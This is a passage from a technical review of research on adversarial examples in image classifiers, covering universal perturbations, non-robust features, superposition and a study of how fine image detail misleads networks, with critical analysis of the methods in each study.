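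Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues did not target a particular wrong class, yet most perturbed images ended up in a few classes. *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (2018) reports that a standard network assigned nearly every perturbed image to the same wrong class, while adversarially trained networks gave more varied answers. Standard networks would be expected to do this if the perturbation carried features of that class. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggest instead that the few classes they observed take up large regions of the space of possible images, so moving an image in many different directions leads to one of them.

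### Correlating the output scores

A network gives every class a score, and the class with the highest score is its answer. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, recorded all the scores for an image, for a perturbation and for their sum. They then compared the sum's scores with those of each part, using the Pearson correlation:

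r = Σ (pᵢ − p̄)(qᵢ − q̄) ÷ √( Σ (pᵢ − p̄)² · Σ (qᵢ − q̄)² )

Here pᵢ and qᵢ are the scores of class i for the two inputs, and p̄ and q̄ are the averages over all classes. The correlation is 1 if the two sets of scores rise and fall together in exact proportion, 0 if they have no linear relationship, and −1 if one rises exactly as the other falls.

Suppose a network with three classes gives these scores:

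| Input | Cat | Dog | Sea lion | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 7 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Perturbation | 1 | 1 | 7 | 3 |
| Sum | 3 | 1 | 11 | 5 |

The image's scores differ from their average by 3, −3 and 0, and the sum's by −2, −4 and 6. The products of these differences add up to −6 + 12 + 0 = 6, and dividing by √(18 × 56) gives a correlation of r = 0.19. For the perturbation and the sum, the products add up to 4 + 8 + 24 = 36, and dividing by √(24 × 56) gives r = 0.98. The sum's scores therefore correlate strongly with the perturbation's and only weakly with the image's.

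To check the measure, Zhang and colleagues took 1,000 pairs of ordinary ImageNet photographs and added the photographs in each pair together. In 445 pairs, the network gave the sum the same class as one of the photographs, and in 96% of these, that photograph had the higher correlation. In the other 555 pairs, the network's output was a third class, which the correlations can't predict.

### Universal perturbations, single-image perturbations and noise

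In *Supplementary Material to Understanding Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) give the correlations for one photograph on each of three networks. The first number in each cell is the sum's correlation with the photograph, and the second is the sum's correlation with whatever they added to the photograph.

| Added to the photograph | VGG19 | ResNet-152 | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
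| Random noise | 0.97 / 0.21 | 0.97 / 0.24 | 0.92 / 0.56 |
| Universal, towards a chosen class | 0.06 / 0.95 | −0.12 / 0.91 | 0.10 / 0.89 |
| Universal, towards any wrong class | 0.14 / 0.84 | −0.04 / 0.76 | 0.25 / 0.62 |
| Single-image, towards a chosen class | 0.62 / 0.25 | 0.69 / 0.17 | 0.42 / 0.37 |
| Single-image, towards any wrong class | 0.95 / −0.01 | 0.94 / −0.11 | 0.98 / 0.06 |

When a universal perturbation towards a chosen class is added to a photograph, the network's scores depend almost entirely on the perturbation, whereas with random noise they depend on the photograph. A perturbation made for a single image behaves like noise in this test, even though it changes the network's answer. Zhang and colleagues explain that such a perturbation forms features only in combination with its image.

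A rough calculation supports this explanation. If the two parts' scores are uncorrelated, the squares of their correlations with the sum's scores add up to the share of the variation in the sum's scores that the parts account for separately. For VGG19 and a chosen class, this share is 91% for the universal perturbation but only 45% for the single-image one. The rest must come from how the network responds to the combination.

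The contrast may partly reflect the strength of the attacks. VGG19 gave the chosen class, "sea lion", a probability of 100% with the universal perturbation but only 8% with the single-image one. A stronger single-image attack might move the scores further from those of the photograph. The table also has only one photograph per network, and a correlation of zero is not always the right baseline. On AlexNet, noise that left the answer unchanged still had a correlation of 0.56 with the sum, perhaps because the network gives certain classes higher scores whatever the input. The 0.62 for AlexNet in the third row is therefore weak evidence that the perturbation dominates.

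The universal perturbation towards "sea lion" failed on a photograph of a pineapple. VGG19 still classified the image as "pineapple", and the correlations were 0.85 with the photograph and 0.28 with the perturbation. The photograph also dominated when the team added a picture of a jeep to it, so universal perturbations evidently fail on some images because the network responds very strongly to those images.

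Sun, Sun and Zhao (2025), in *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, measured the entropy of each layer in seven networks. Entropy is low when a few units account for most of a layer's activity. In early layers, images with and without a universal perturbation had similar entropy. In deep layers, the perturbed images had much lower entropy, close to that of the perturbation alone. This fits the correlation results, but two inputs can have the same entropy while activating different units, so comparing entropy is a less specific test than correlation.

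### Computing the pattern from unrelated images

Zhang and colleagues conclude that universal perturbations contain features of their own and that images act as noise to them. In a shorter paper, *Universal Adversarial Perturbations are Not Bugs, They are Features* (Benz, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), the team says a little more cautiously that the perturbations "behave like features".

If images are only noise to the pattern, the choice of images used to compute it should matter little. The team computed patterns for ImageNet networks from ImageNet itself and from three other photo collections. Each figure is the share of ImageNet test images that the pattern pushed into the chosen class, averaged over eight classes.

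| Source of the images | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | VGG16 | VGG19 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 48.6% | 59.9% | 75.0% | 71.6% | 66.3% |
| COCO (everyday objects) | 47.2% | 59.8% | 75.1% | 68.8% | 65.7% |
| VOC (everyday objects) | 46.9% | 58.9% | 74.7% | 68.8% | 65.2% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 42.6% | 60.0% | 73.4% | 64.5% | 62.5% |

Replacing ImageNet with photographs of scenes lowered the result by at most 7 percentage points. The pattern's features must therefore come mainly from what the network had already learned, not from the images used to compute it.

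But when the team computed patterns on plain white images or random noise instead of photographs, the patterns pushed fewer than 1% of test images into the chosen class. VGG19 gave "sea lion" the highest score when it received the white-image pattern alone, but it classified only 0.1% of photographs as sea lions when the pattern was added to them. Adding the pattern to a photograph is the harder test because the pattern has to outweigh a real image, whereas a pattern given alone has nothing to compete with, like the strong coordinate in the worked example when zeros fill the gap.

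### A pattern that never occurs in the data

The correlation test measures how strongly a network responds to an injected pattern. It does not show that the pattern occurs in natural images or that the network uses it there.

The worked example shows that a classifier can be sensitive to coordinates it does not use. In the version used to explain Nakkiran's bugs, 400 extra coordinates are always zero in the data but keep small leftover weights. Shifting each of them by 0.3 in the direction of its weight's sign adds 0.6 to the classifier's total, far more than an ordinary input does, so the classifier outputs +1 for this pattern of shifts alone and for the pattern plus practically any input. By the reasoning of Zhang and colleagues, the pattern has dominant features and the inputs are noise. Yet deleting the extra coordinates would not change the classifier's output on any ordinary input.

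The classifier relies on the 400 weak coordinates, but a shift of 0.3 in them adds only 0.3 to the total, so the test would rank the pattern the classifier ignores above the one it uses.

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) prove in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* that trained networks can have this weakness. They assume that the data vary only along some of the possible directions, and that training changes only the first of the network's two layers. As in the worked example, the weights along the unused directions then keep their random starting values. If there are enough unused directions, with high probability a small perturbation along those directions alone reverses the network's answer, and the same perturbation works on many inputs. Starting from smaller weights or penalising large ones makes the network more robust to such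 perturbations.

Photographs only approximately meet this assumption. Melamed and colleagues found that 216 of CIFAR-10's 3,072 directions account for 95% of its variance. The images vary a little along the remaining directions, so training does change the weights there, and a faint pattern along those directions could predict the label.

### Evidence from other networks

If a universal perturbation contained features of real sea lions, other networks that recognise sea lions should respond to it. Zhang and colleagues computed a perturbation for each of five networks and tested it on the other four. Each perturbation made its own network classify 50 to 83% of images as "sea lion". Between VGG16 and VGG19, which have nearly the same design, the rate was 14% in one direction and 45% in the other. For every other pair, it was below 2%. In those pairs, the perturbations still changed 35 to 60%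 of the classifications, but to other classes. This suggests that much of what the perturbations contain is specific to one network or one family of designs.

Park, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, tested more directly whether the patterns help to classify natural images. They repeated the 2019 random-target experiment with universal perturbations and compared the results with those from single-image perturbations. Their main dataset has ten groups of ImageNet classes, so chance accuracy is 10%.

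| Dataset and limit | Single-image perturbations | Universal perturbations |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet groups, L2, 6 | 74.5% | 23.2% |
| ImageNet groups, L-infinity, 8/255 | 78.7% | 26.5% |
| CIFAR-10, L2, 1 | 64.3% | 23.3% |

This reverses the order from the correlation test. A new network learns far more about real classes from single-image perturbations, which look like noise when given to a network alone, than from universal ones. The new network's score fell gradually as each perturbation had to work on more images, from 57.1% with 2 images to 34.3% with 16 and 19.1% with 256.

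Leaked robust features may account for part of the universal score. A linear classifier restricted to a robust network's features reached 22.3% accuracy after training on the universal dataset with the L-infinity limit. With fixed targets, where robust features point to the wrong class, a new network reached at most 19.1%. Universal perturbations therefore contain some useful non-robust features, but the evidence is an accuracy at most 9 points above chance.

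The low scores may also understate what the patterns contain. Universal perturbations for one class are very similar, so a new network can fit its training data by memorising a single pattern, without learning anything that transfers to real birds. Park and colleagues found that using more patterns helped only slightly, but even patterns computed separately had similar content, so this result doesn't rule out the explanation.

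When magnified, the patterns contain recognisable pieces of the target class, such as the heads of birds, dogs and cats, which suggests that they are not just leftover random weights. The most recognisable patches also had the strongest effect on the network. A robust network did not respond to the patterns, however much Park and colleagues amplified them. So a pattern can resemble a bird to people and to a standard network without containing the features a robust network uses to recognise birds.

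### Evidence from natural images

Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, offer the best evidence that networks use the directions they are sensitive to. They found directions in image space along which small changes strongly affect a class score. One such direction added faint diamond-shaped stripes that made the network classify deer and other images as "frog". They then reduced natural images to their components along the most sensitive directions and gave the result to the trained network. In many cases, a relatively small number of these directions was enough for most of the network's accuracy, while the same number of insensitive directions was much less useful.

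This result was not guaranteed. In the worked example, keeping only the 400 extra coordinates would leave only zeros and give 50% accuracy. The sensitive directions that Jetley and colleagues found must therefore carry information about the class in natural images. But the researchers tested many directions together, and some of the reduced images still showed recognisable objects, so the set probably included robust features as well. The result also does not show that a network uses any particular universal perturbation.

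Jetley and colleagues also argue that suppressing a network's response to these directions must lower its accuracy. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned their seven networks to classify correctly even when a few units dominate a layer. The share of images that universal perturbations pushed into the chosen class fell from 79% to 3% on average, but accuracy on ordinary images fell by only about 2 points. Either the networks' accuracy had depended little on their response to those patterns, or the networks came to rely on other features during fine-tuning.

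But training a network not to respond to some patterns may leave it responsive to others. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues fine-tuned a network on images with universal perturbations, a new perturbation computed for the fine-tuned network still changed 76% of its predictions, compared with 94% before fine-tuning.

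## Classifying from one part of a network's internal representation

The experiments so far isolated features in the input image, but researchers can also isolate them inside a trained network. They run an ordinary photograph through the first layers, delete some of the internal values, and have the remaining layers classify the photograph from the rest. The photograph is unaltered, but the later layers receive values unlike any they received in training.

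### Sorting channels by how much noise they tolerate

In *Distilling Robust and Non-Robust Features in Adversarial Examples by Information Bottleneck*, Kim, Lee and Ro (2021) classified images from one part of a network's internal representation. They used two networks, VGG-16 and a Wide ResNet, adversarially trained with an L-infinity limit of 0.03 (about 8/255). They worked on the last convolutional layer, where each unit, called a channel, produces a grid of values, one for every position in the image.

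An information bottleneck restricts how much information can pass through a layer. Kim and colleagues create one with random noise and use it to sort the channels, separately for each image:

1. Run the image through the network up to the chosen layer and record the values of every channel.
2. Add random noise to each channel, with a separate noise size σ for each, and pass the result through the remaining layers.
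3. Adjust the noise sizes, but not the network's weights, to minimise the loss given below.
4. Call a channel robust if its σ² ends up above a threshold T, and non-robust otherwise. T is the largest natural variance of any channel.
5. Set one group of channels to zero and let the remaining layers classify from the other group.

The loss is

error on the correct label + β · ½ · Σ ( s²/σ² + log(σ²/s²) − 1 )

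where s² is a channel's natural variance, the sum runs over the channels, and β sets the weight of the second term. The idea is that a channel which tolerates a lot of noise without spoiling the prediction should also withstand an attack.

The table gives the accuracy of VGG-16. For the attacked images, the team kept the groups they had found on the clean versions.

| Dataset | Images | All channels | Robust only | Non-robust only |
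|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Clean | 79.7% | 99.9% | 34.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 44.7% | 99.4% | 20.6% |
| SVHN | Clean | 90.4% | 99.8% | 57.1% |
| SVHN | PGD | 48.9% | 97.9% | 32.2% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Clean | 34.0% | 83.1% | 7.5% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | PGD | 16.1% | 77.6% | 4.7% |

The team then sorted the channels again using the attacked images. When a PGD attack had fooled the network, classifying from the non-robust channels alone gave the same wrong answer as the whole network 93 to 96% of the time on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and 64 to 66% of the time on Tiny-ImageNet. Kim and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are the main cause of adversarial examples.

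In standard networks, the method failed to separate the channels in this way. Very few channels counted as robust, and the non-robust group was more accurate. The team argued that this is because standard networks rely heavily on non-robust features. But the non-robust group contained nearly all the channels, so it would be more accurate in any case.

### How the correct label affects the sorting

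The robust channels alone classify far more accurately than all the channels together. On Tiny-ImageNet, deleting the other channels more than doubled the accuracy. This result is suspect because step 3 uses the correct label of each image, so the choice of channels can reveal that label to the network.

The second term of the loss is smallest when a channel's noise equals its natural variance, which by definition never exceeds T. A channel with no effect on the prediction would settle at that variance and count as non-robust. At a minimum of the loss, a channel's noise can exceed T only if more noise makes the correct label more likely. This can happen when a later step cuts off negative values, because noise then raises the channel's average output. The "robust" group may therefore consist largely of channels that favour the correct class.

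Suppose that in an attacked photograph of a deer, four channels favour "deer" and six favour "frog", all equally strongly, so the network classifies the photograph as "frog". If someone uses the correct label to select the four channels that favour "deer", those channels on their own give "deer", and the other six give "frog". Both results would hold even if all ten channels were equally easy to attack.

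The evidence that the non-robust group is more fragile than the whole layer is mixed. Under PGD on CIFAR-10, the non-robust group lost 41% of its clean accuracy and the whole layer lost 44%. Under the Carlini–Wagner attack, another gradient-based method, the non-robust group lost 61% and the whole layer lost 49%.

The team also designed an attack that makes the network's error more sensitive to the non-robust channels. It lowered VGG-16's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 79.7% to 27.4%. The same attack aimed at the robust channels lowered accuracy to 35.9%, so those channels were also easy to exploit.

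To see what the groups respond to, Kim and colleagues generated images that activate each group as strongly as possible. For attacked photographs, the images for the robust group generally resembled the correct class, and those for the non-robust group resembled the wrong class the network had chosen. They infer that non-robust features can be meaningful to people, contrary to what Ilyas and colleagues had suggested. However, these images come from adversarially trained networks, whose features tend to be recognisable. A channel classed as non-robust in such a network may still be more robust than most features of a standard network.

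### Deleting channels

Setting channels to zero has the drawbacks described in the first section. If several layers follow, they combine the channels, so a zero changes how they process the remaining channels. This does not happen if only a linear classifier follows, because a zero then removes only that channel's contribution to each class score. The problem is probably limited in the experiment of Kim and colleagues, because the last convolutional layer is close to the output.

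Setting the other channels to zero also removes any evidence they carry for other classes, as in the worked example, which may partly explain the robust channels' near-perfect scores. A harder test would be to choose the channels without using the label, replace the rest with values from another image, and compare the result with those from random groups of channels of the same size.

The sorting also depends on β, which the team chose by comparing the accuracies of the two groups. In some networks, the non-robust group became more accurate than the other when β exceeded 5.

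A single unit may also be the wrong piece to delete. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes language models in which individual neurons detect French text. Deleting one of these neurons raised the loss by 8% in a model with 70 million weights, but by only 0.2% in a model with 6.9 billion. The larger model evidently relies much less on its neuron, even though that neuron still detects French. Conversely, one unit may take part in several features, and deleting it then damages all of them.

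### Superposition

Units have to share features in a network with superposition, which stores more features than it has units. Suppose two units store three features, "dog", "frog" and "truck", as directions 120 degrees apart:

- dog = (1, 0)
- frog = (−0.5, 0.87)
- truck = (−0.5, −0.87)

The network computes a reading for each feature by multiplying each of the two unit values by the matching component of that feature's direction and adding the products. When only "frog" is active, with strength 1, the readings are 1 for frog and −0.5 for each of the others. Neither unit represents only one feature, so deleting a unit does not cleanly remove a single feature. Deleting the second unit, for example, changes the readings to 0.25 for frog, 0.25 for truck and −0.5 for dog, which no longer distinguish a frog from a truck.

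Sharing works because most features are absent from most images, so the overlaps add little to each reading and the network can learn to ignore small values. An attacker can defeat this by changing many features slightly at once. Suppose 50 other features each overlap with the dog feature by 0.1, and the network ignores readings below 0.3. In an ordinary photograph without a dog, two of the 50 might be fully active and add 0.2, which the network ignores. An attacker who can change every feature by 0.1 raises the dog reading by only 0.1 directly, but the 50 other features add another 50 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.5. The total of 0.6 is above the threshold, so the network responds as if a dog were present.

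A unit can respond to several features without superposition if the features' directions are perpendicular to each other but not aligned with the units. Such features do not interfere with each other, so sharing units in this way would complicate deleting units but would not make the network easier to attack.

### Toy models and ResNet-18

Gorton and Lewis varied superposition directly in their toy networks with 100 features and 20 units. Each network compresses an input x to h = Wx and tries to rebuild it as

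ReLU( Wᵀh + b )

where W and b are learned and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The number of features stored per unit is roughly the sum of the squared weights divided by 20, because the weights of a stored feature have a length of about 1.

They trained 30 networks on data in which each feature was present between 10% and 100% of the time. When features were rarer, the networks stored more of them and were easier to attack, except in a range where features formed pairs with opposite directions and vulnerability dropped. Changing how often features occur also changes the data, which might affect vulnerability in other ways. Adversarial training avoids this problem because the underlying data stay the same. It reduced superposition, as noted earlier, and also lowered vulnerability. Many of the resulting networks were more robust than their feature count would predict, so the arrangement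 of the features seems to matter too.

Nobody knows ResNet-18's true features, so Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rebuilds a layer's values from a few directions, chosen from a much larger learned set. With the same number of active directions, the autoencoders rebuilt the values of more robust networks more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis interpret as a sign of less superposition. But the accuracy could also be higher because the more robust networks had stopped using non-robust features, leaving fewer features to rebuild.

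They also counted the active directions in attacked images. In the last stage of the network, PGD raised the average from 126 to 351, as one would expect if attacks activate many overlapping features. The one-step fast gradient sign method raised it only to 128, so not every attack causes a large rise.

Adversarial training does not always reduce the number of features. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, estimated how many features a layer effectively uses with

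F = exp( −Σ p · log p )

where p is each direction's share of the total activity in a sparse autoencoder. Four equally active directions give F = 4, while one with 97% of the activity and three with 1% each give 1.2. On two-class versions of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, adversarial training raised F to as much as twice its original value. On the ten-class versions, F fell by up to 60%. Wider networks were more likely to gain features. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, F fell in the early layers but rose strongly in the deeper ones.

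These results contradict the simple claim that networks become robust by reducing superposition, but they do not directly contradict the ResNet-18 results of Gorton and Lewis, who used another dataset and measured reconstruction error instead of activity. Both methods depend on how well sparse autoencoders find a network's real features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes that autoencoders whose directions barely move from their random starting values score almost as well as fully trained ones on several common tests.

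Width was also debated on an online forum in 2023. Stephen Casper objected that deep, narrow networks are more robust than shallow, wide ones, even though narrow layers should be more crowded. A commenter replied that the theory predicts no such difference if both networks learn the same features with the same number of neurons.

### Attacks that follow the overlap

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) uses a task in which the correct class is always known. Each input number is evidence for one class, and the correct class is the one with the most total evidence. An attack counts as successful only if it changes the network's answer without changing the correct class.

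The network compresses the input to a few internal values, h = Vx, and computes the score of each class c as w_c · h. To raise the score of class t relative to class s by as much as possible, an attacker with an L2 limit should use

perturbation ∝ Vᵀ( w_t − w_s )

In the trained networks, the internal representations of inputs from class c point in nearly the same direction as the class's own vector, w_c. The best attack from class s to class t therefore changes the evidence for every class c in proportion to w_c · (w_t − w_s), even when c is unrelated to s or t. PGD's perturbations had cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97 with this direction.

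The match alone is weak evidence about superposition, because PGD should find the best direction in any network this simple. The team's control is more informative: when the network had as many internal values as classes, the class directions became perpendicular and all 1,000 attacks failed. The team also forced one class to stay perpendicular to the rest, and attacks between the other classes then did not change that class's inputs.

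The same setting may also explain why attacks transfer between networks. When the inputs were independent of one another, networks with different seeds arranged the classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. Transfer rose to 98% when correlations between the inputs forced every network into nearly the same arrangement.

Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers on photographs, with a narrow layer before the final classifier. In one example, an attack that made a model classify a truck as a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", as expected from the overlaps. Across CIFAR-10 attacks, the predicted and actual effects on the other classes had a correlation of 0.89 when the layer had two units. The correlation was only 0.16 with ten units, one per class, because there was less overlap and so less of a pattern to predict.

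But the networks with ten units were still vulnerable to attack. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports that robustness stayed low and roughly constant as the layer's width changed. Overlap between the classes in the last layer therefore cannot be the main reason these networks are vulnerable, although features in earlier layers may still overlap. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

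### How this account differs from the non-robust-feature account

Ilyas and colleagues attribute adversarial vulnerability to fragile predictive patterns in the data, whereas the superposition account attributes it to how a network stores its features. On this account, the same pattern can be robust in a network that gives it its own direction and fragile in one where its direction overlaps with those of other patterns.

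A network trained on robust features alone should be robust if fragile patterns in the data are the whole problem. If the problem is crowding, the network should remain vulnerable as long as it stores more features than it has room for. Training on the robust dataset of 2019 gave partial robustness, which fits a mixture of the two accounts but also fits Crawford and colleagues' explanation that fragile features had returned.

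Training on perturbations is a better test. Gorton and Lewis suggest that new networks can learn real classes from mislabelled images because the perturbations contain interfering combinations of useful features. The formula above shows one way this could work with random targets. The perturbation always adds some real evidence for the target class, so a new network can learn from it, much as in Goh's robust feature leakage. Neither this mechanism nor leakage can easily explain the fixed-target result, and non-robust features in the data explain it better.

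Superposition may also cause tests on trained networks to overstate how well one kind of feature works in ordinary photographs. An image that carries only that kind activates fewer features, so there is less interference between them, and the network may detect them more accurately than it does in an ordinary photograph.

The two accounts are compatible in several respects. A reading distorted by overlap still predicts the label on ordinary images and reverses under attack, so it is a useful non-robust feature by the 2019 definition. If the overlap is specific to one network, the attack will fool only that network, like Nakkiran's bugs. Fragile patterns in the data also give a network more features to store, which increases the overlap.

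*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) tested this last connection in the same kind of toy network that Gorton and Lewis used. Of the 100 features, 30 were strong (multiplied by 6) and 70 were faint (multiplied by 0.2). Adversarial training removed exactly the 70 faint features at each of four levels of rarity. Standard training kept all 100 features at two of those levels. On this view, adversarial training reduces superposition because it discards non-robust features.

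The result depends heavily on how Elimadi built the data. The loss is the squared reconstruction error, so failing to reconstruct a faint feature adds only about 1/900 as much to the loss as failing to reconstruct a strong one that occurs equally often. The task also has no labels, so "non-robust" here means only "faint", not "correlated with the label until an attack reverses it". The experiment shows that the two accounts can both be true of one network, but it doesn't show that adversarially trained image classifiers lose superposition for this reason.

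## Removing and transplanting fine detail in ordinary photographs

Most of the experiments so far used perturbed or rebuilt images, so they don't show how much non-robust features matter in ordinary photographs. In *Natural Jammers* (October 2026), Jiaming Zhang and three co-authors look for photographs in which such features mislead a standard network without any attack. They remove the fine detail from these photographs, or move it to others, and check whether the network's prediction changes.

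### Four groups of photographs

The team ran a standard ResNet-50 and a robust one on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The robust network had learned to withstand L2 perturbations of up to 1. A perturbation of size 1, spread evenly over a 224-by-224-pixel image, changes each color value by about two thirds of one brightness step. The team then sorted the photographs by which network classified them correctly.

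| Group | Photographs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 33,071 | 66.1% |
| Only the standard network right | 5,002 | 10.0% |
| Only the robust network right | 2,140 | 4.3% |
| Neither right | 9,787 | 19.6% |

The standard network is 76% accurate, and the robust network is 70% accurate. The team calls the 2,140 photographs that only the robust network gets right "jammed". They theorize that non-robust features in these photographs point to a wrong class and outweigh the evidence for the right one. They think non-robust features are also why only the standard network gets another 5,002 photographs right.

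They repeated the sorting with 17 robust networks of five designs, each paired with a standard network of the same design. The jammed share stayed between 3.1% and 5.3%, while the share that only the standard network got right ranged from 7.6% to 21.0%.

### Spatial frequency

Any image is a sum of striped wave patterns, and a calculation called the Fourier transform finds the strength and position of each one. A wave's spatial frequency is the number of times it repeats across the image. Low frequencies make up broad areas of light and dark, and high frequencies make up fine texture and sharp edges.

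A low-pass filter deletes every wave above a chosen frequency r, called the radius, and adds up the rest:

filtered image = F⁻¹( M · F(x) )

Here F is the Fourier transform, F⁻¹ is its inverse, and M is 1 for frequencies up to r and 0 for higher ones. Removing the higher frequencies blurs the picture. In a picture 224 pixels wide, the finest stripes left repeat about every 4.5 pixels at r = 50 and every 7.5 pixels at r = 30.

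Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019) split CIFAR-10 images in this way in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*. They show eight images that a ResNet-18 classified correctly from the fine detail alone but misclassified from the coarse part, although the coarse part looks almost the same as the original. They picked these eight images, so we can't tell from them how often this happens.

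Yin and colleagues trained ImageNet networks on heavily filtered photographs and tested them on photographs filtered the same way. The networks reached about 50% accuracy from fine detail that is nearly invisible to people, and over 30% from photographs reduced to blobs of colour. Fine detail is therefore enough for fairly good accuracy, and *Natural Jammers* tests, by filtering, whether a network trained on ordinary photographs uses it.

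### Removing the fine detail

The team filtered the photographs and ran the standard network on them again, keeping each photograph in its original group.

| Group | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the standard network right | 100% | 23.7% | 30 |
| Only the robust network right | 0% | 31.8% | 50 |
| Both right | 100% | 85.1% | 50 |

They conclude that the standard network depends on fine detail for its successes in the first group, and that fine detail caused many of its errors in the second. The fall and the recovery were measured at different radii, so their sizes are not directly comparable.

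The groups also differ greatly in size, which the percentages don't show. At r = 50, the filter corrects the network's answer on about 680 jammed photographs but makes it wrong on about 4,900 photographs that both networks had classified correctly.

Some of that damage may have occurred because the network had never trained on blurred photographs. Yin and colleagues also trained an ImageNet network on photographs passed through a stricter filter, which kept only waves that repeat at most 22 times in either direction. It reached 70.8% accuracy, compared with 76.2% for a standard network. A network that learns to rely on the coarse part of a photograph can therefore be nearly as accurate as a standard one.

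### Moving the fine detail to another photograph

Filtering is a form of ablation. For the matching injection test, the team combined the coarse part of a photograph that both networks got right, x_c, with the fine detail of a jammed one, x_j:

hybrid = F⁻¹( M · F(x_c) + (1 − M) · F(x_j) )

with r = 50. They counted how often the standard network gave the hybrid the same wrong label that it had given the jammed photograph. This happened in 0.17% of pairs, averaged over five random pairings. With a thousand equally common answers, coincidence alone would give 0.1%. When the team instead put a jammed photograph back together from its own two parts, the network repeated its wrong answer 99.9% of the time.

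They infer that fine detail misleads the network only when combined with the spatial structure of the photograph it came from, and call this "spectral-spatial locking". Universal perturbations, by contrast, carry their class from one image to another, although the survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) reports that they too consist mainly of high frequencies.

If they are right, fine detail and its setting act like the two inputs of the AND circuit in the first section. But the same results can arise if the network just adds up evidence. Suppose that in a jammed photograph the coarse part favours the right class by 1 point and the fine detail favours a wrong class by 2. The network answers wrongly, and removing the fine detail corrects it. In the other photograph, the coarse part favours the right class by 5 points. Adding the same fine detail has the same 2-point effect there, but the right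 class still leads by 3, so the answer doesn't change.

The choice of photographs makes this explanation plausible. The photographs that receive the fine detail come from the group both networks got right, where the right class probably leads by a wide margin. The wrong class also has an advantage in its original photograph. *ELODI* (Zhao, Shen and colleagues, 2022) studied the new errors that appear when one network replaces another. When one of two standard ResNet-18s misclassified a photograph that the other got right, the wrong class usually ranked high in the other network's scores too. Much of the original photograph therefore already supports the wrong class, and a small increase in that class's score is enough to cause the error. In an unrelated photograph, that class starts with almost no support.

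The reassembly control does not settle the matter. Putting a photograph's own parts back together recreates the original apart from rounding, so the 99.9% shows only that the splitting does no damage. Three further tests would be more informative:

- Move the fine detail to photographs in which the same wrong class is already a close second.
- Move fine detail from correctly classified photographs, to see whether right labels carry over any better than wrong ones.
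- Shift the fine detail by a few pixels relative to its own coarse part, which would test directly whether the alignment matters.

### Small crops

The team also cropped the photographs towards the centre and enlarged them back to full size. Tighter crops raised the standard network's accuracy on jammed photographs but lowered it on those that only the standard network had classified correctly. On photographs that both networks had classified correctly, its accuracy fell to 79.9%. The team suggests that many misleading patterns lie near the edges or in the background. Accuracy on the jammed photographs recovered with all six resizing methods they tried, and also when they painted over a 2% border instead of cropping it.

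They describe cropping as another way to break the alignment between fine detail and spatial structure, but a crop moves both together. It changes where they fall on the network's pixel grid, and standard networks are sensitive to small shifts of any kind.

Next, they cropped 2% from the edges and sorted all the photographs again, using both networks' new answers. Of the 2,140 jammed photographs, 738 were no longer jammed, but 873 others now were. With an 8% crop, 2,291 photographs were jammed, and only 35% of the photographs jammed before or after the crop were jammed both times. The turnover was similar after mild filtering and on six other datasets. The team calls this the "Substitution Paradox" because a crop disables individual misleading patterns, but others take their place.

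### Groups chosen by outcome

The standard network scores 0% on jammed photographs because the team selected ones that it got wrong, so any change that affects its answers can only raise this score. Likewise, its 100% score on the photographs that only it got right can only fall.

Selecting photographs by which network classifies them correctly can by itself produce large changes in accuracy, even when features play no role. Suppose two networks are each right half of the time, independently, on 1,000 borderline photographs, and any small change to a photograph redraws both answers at random with the same odds. Before the change, only the second network is right on about 250 photographs. On these, the first network's accuracy rises from 0% to 50% after any change. On the roughly 250 that only the first network gets right, its accuracy falls from 100% to 50%. After the change, there are again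 about 250 photographs that only the second network gets right, but only about 62 of them are the same as before.

This reproduces the recovery, the fall, and the turnover with a steady total. Real answers are less random, since about two thirds of the jammed photographs stay jammed after a 2% crop. But filtering removes fine detail and cropping enlarges it, and both raise accuracy on the jammed group and lower it on the group that only the standard network got right. Selection would explain this, because any disturbance should then have the same effects. The tests with six resizing methods and a painted border show that the result doesn't depend on one resizing method, but they don't rule out selection, because each of them also disturbs the photograph.

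The study's formal definition has a similar weakness, because it counts a misclassified photograph as jammed if any change that preserves its meaning leads to the right answer. *ImageNet-Hard* (Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) tried 324 combinations of zoom and position on every ImageNet photograph. A standard ResNet-50 was right on 75.8% of photographs with the usual crop and on 96.8% with at least one of the 324. Some crop therefore corrected 87% of its errors, whereas 324 different random guesses would include the right answer only 32% of the time. Most errors could thus count as jamming under the formal definition.

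Taesiri and colleagues also found that enlarging and cropping raised the network's accuracy on ImageNet-A from 0.09% to 14.58%. They attribute the gain to objects being near the centre of the picture. But ImageNet-A consists of photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 had misclassified them, so part of the gain probably comes from this selection.

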